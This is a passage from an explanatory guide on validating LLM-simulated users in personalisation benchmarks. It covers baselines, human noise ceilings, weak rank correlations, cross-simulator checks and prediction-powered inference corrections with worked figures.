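A Gaussian copula, which matched the best language model in the same study, is also a good comparison for predicting a whole population's answers to existing questions. For new chatbot responses, the builder could use a rule that always picks the longer response. People in PRISM-X favoured longer replies, so if simulated users don't predict people's choices better than this rule, the benchmark may be measuring little more than length.

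A second human sample of the same size shows how much of a mismatch is due to chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored such samples against the 100 employees in their study. Eight language models had a better overall score than the average human sample. On the distribution of answers alone, the human samples averaged 0.99 out of 1 and no language model exceeded 0.90. This gap didn't show in the overall score because two of its other components varied greatly even between samples of real people.

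Self-consistency provides the ceiling. If the majority's choice matches 60 per cent of people, simulated users match 70 per cent and people match their own earlier choices 85 per cent of the time, then

share of the possible improvement = (70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 40 per cent.

Dividing 70 by 85, as in Park and colleagues' best-known result, would give a more flattering 82 per cent.

### Test spread, groups and ranking separately

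To test spread on two-way choices, the builder needs several people to judge each pair of responses. The builder can then compare how often two people disagree when they belong to the same group and when they belong to different groups, and repeat the comparison with the simulated users.

Improving one kind of accuracy can reduce another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared different ways of turning each decision model's probabilities into answers. For one model, Jev 1.13, drawing answers at random according to the probabilities, rather than rounding the average, raised the score for the distribution of answers from 0.77 to 0.91 but cut the score for the correlations between questions from 0.66 to 0.35. Builders should choose the method before any scoring, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick which test to pass.

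A simulator can also predict individual answers accurately and still get the differences between groups wrong. Hullman and colleagues report a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but a regression that used them in place of human labels was off by about 30 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when the errors differ between groups. If a simulator slightly overrates a method for women and slightly underrates it for men, the errors cancel out in the overall average but add up in the difference between women and men.

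#### Why a high correlation over four methods is weak evidence

There are only 24 ways to order four methods, so a simulation that ranked them at random would get the order exactly right about 4 per cent of the time. The rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, is 1 for the correct order and 0.8 for each of the three orders that swap two neighbouring methods, so a random ranking would reach at least 0.8 one time in six.

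The correct order is even easier to guess in real benchmarks, because some differences are predictable. Suppose two of four methods have had preference training, and everyone expects those two to rank above the others. If they do, only four orders are possible, and a guess has a one in four chance of being exactly right.

PRISM-X showed that correlating scores instead of ranks has the same weakness. A simulator that gave both trained models a strength of 0.30 and the other two 0.20 would correlate with the human strengths at 0.95, but its scores would not show whether personalisation beats pooling.

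A report is more informative if it lists each pair of methods separately, with the human gap, the simulated gap and the uncertainty of both. Ten methods form 45 pairs, which is enough to see how large a gap must be before the simulation usually gets its direction right. Hullman and colleagues expect simulated rankings to be coarser than they look, and say that only comparisons with human data can show how coarse.

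When two methods perform similarly, the human sample may also be too small to show which is better. Distinguishing a 51 per cent win rate from an even split requires about 9,600 comparisons, while distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate requires about 380 on the same basis. If the human result is compatible with either method being better, the builder should record the pair as undecided, because it cannot show whether the simulation ranked the two methods correctly.

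### Repeat the test with another simulator

A result that holds for only one simulator may reflect that model's biases. Huang and Lee gave three models the same profiles and asked each to predict whether people would agree that vaccines are safe. Among the real respondents, 70 per cent agreed, 26 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini overestimated trust, predicting that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimated it, predicting that 34 per cent would disagree.

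Simulators can share errors, so their agreement does not replace a check against the human sample. Disagreement between them is more informative, because at least one must be wrong.

Each new version of a model needs its own check, because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the latest releases were often clearly worse than earlier ones and never clearly better. Repeating the test is cheap once the human answers have been collected. Running 11 new models on 100 profiles cost Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė about $15 in total.

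### Correct the simulated score with human judgements

Adding simulated users does not remove a simulator's bias, but a human sample can measure the error, and the builder can then subtract it:

corrected estimate = simulated average + average (human − simulated) in the human sample.

Suppose 10,000 simulated users rate a personalised model 12 points above a pooled one, on average. The benchmark's builder then recruits 500 real people and simulates each of them. The real people rate the personalised model 3 points higher on average, and their simulated counterparts rate it 11 points higher. The simulated gain is 11 − 3 = 8 points too high for this sample, so the corrected gain is 12 − 8 = 4 points.

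This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily produced predictions. The simulated counterparts of the people in the sample gained 11 points, compared with 12 in the whole simulated population, so the sample seems to contain slightly too few of the people who benefit. Correcting for this raises the estimated gain from the 3 points that people reported to 4.

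That adjustment is only as good as the simulation, so the usual version gives it a weight λ:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the human sample).

With λ = 1 this is the same as the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. When simulated answers are unlimited, the best weight is

λ = r × (standard deviation of human answers / standard deviation of simulated answers),

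where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. If r is 0.2 and the standard deviations are equal, λ is 0.2 and the estimate becomes 3 + 0.2 × (12 − 11) = 3.2 points. If the simulated answers vary too little, λ rises to compensate, so variance collapse alone does no harm here. What matters is whether the simulation puts people in the right order.

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) develop a way to plan studies based on this method. They treat human participants as the gold standard and simulated answers as "potentially informative observations". They then calculate how many of each to buy with a given budget, based on what each costs and how strongly human and simulated answers are correlated.

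#### How many people the simulation saves

The value of the simulated answers depends on r. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with unlimited simulated answers and the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times what the human sample alone would give. So n people provide as much precision as

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²).

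With a limited number N of simulated answers, r² in this formula becomes r² × N / (n + N). The table shows both versions for a sample of 500 people. It also shows the simple correction, which fixes λ at 1, for the case where human and simulated answers have the same variance.

| Correlation r | Simple correction, unlimited simulated answers | Best weight, 10,000 simulated answers | Best weight, unlimited simulated answers |
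|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 313 | 520 | 521 |
| 0.4 | 417 | 590 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 625 | 761 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 1,280 | 1,389 |

If simulated and human answers correlate at 0.2, roughly what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, unlimited simulated answers add as much precision as 21 more people would. PRISM-X paid about £10 a person, so this would save about £210. At a correlation of 0.6, the saving would be about £2,800. The simple correction makes the estimate less precise than the human sample alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

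To measure a gain from personalisation when each person judges both methods, subtract one method's rating from the other's. Chen, Guo and Li show that r is then the correlation between the human and simulated differences, not between the ratings themselves. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts that Ana rates everything highly and Ben rates everything harshly, but not which of them benefits from personalisation. Its ratings will correlate well with theirs. But the subtraction removes the generosity and harshness, so the correlation between the differences could be close to zero.

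In practice, adding simulated responses has reduced the need for human ones only slightly. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were as precise as at most 11,275 human decisions would have been, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. In another application, which added simulated answers to 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, the effective sample size rose by up to 14 per cent. Better simulators should raise the correlation, but people's inconsistency limits how high it can go.

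Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure the bias reliably would be just as satisfied using that data alone. For many benchmarks, they probably would. The correction applies only to the methods that people judged. If a new method writes in a style that the simulator overrates more than earlier ones, the existing correction will be too small, and the builder will need new human ratings.

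### What the correction assumes about the human sample

The correction works however biased the simulator is, if certain conditions hold. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three for the standard method. The human sample and the larger simulated one must represent the same population. The predictions must come from a model that did not learn from the human sample. And all the information the simulator uses must be available for every person in both samples.

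The second condition is easy to break by mistake. A builder might fine-tune the simulator on 500 people's ratings and then use the same 500 people to correct it. The simulator will look more accurate for them than it is for anyone else, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. Using separate groups of people for training and correction avoids this.

An unrepresentative sample is harder to fix. Suppose the simulation overstates the gain by 2 points for younger people, who are 80 per cent of users, and by 20 points for older people, who are the other 20 per cent. The right correction is

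0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points.

If only 5 per cent of the human sample is older, the measured error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 points, and the corrected gain is still 2.7 points too high. Weighting the sample to match the real age mix solves this if the older participants resemble other older users. Weighting does not help if people decline to take part for reasons related to their answers, such as a dislike of chatbots that their profiles do not record. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried was then biased, including using the human answers alone.

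Even a perfectly representative sample corrects only the overall average. If the simulation overstates the gain by 10 points in one half of the population and understates it by 10 in the other, the average error is zero, so the correction changes nothing and the estimate for each half remains wrong by 10 points. Errors this uneven are realistic. In Huang and Lee's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions of views on vaccine safety missed Republicans' answers by an average of 1.62 points on a five-point scale and Democrats' by 0.60.

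Each group or country that a benchmark reports on therefore needs its own human sample, correction and estimate of r, since a simulator may be informative about Americans and nearly useless elsewhere. The total number of people needed grows quickly. Suppose a benchmark covers 20 countries and the builder wants to estimate the share of people in each who prefer a method, with a standard error of 5 points when opinion is evenly split. Without a simulation, that takes 100 people per country, or 2,000 in total. With unlimited simulated answers, it takes 64 per country (1,280 in total) if the correlation is 0.6 in every country, and 96 per country (1,920 in total) if it is 0.2.
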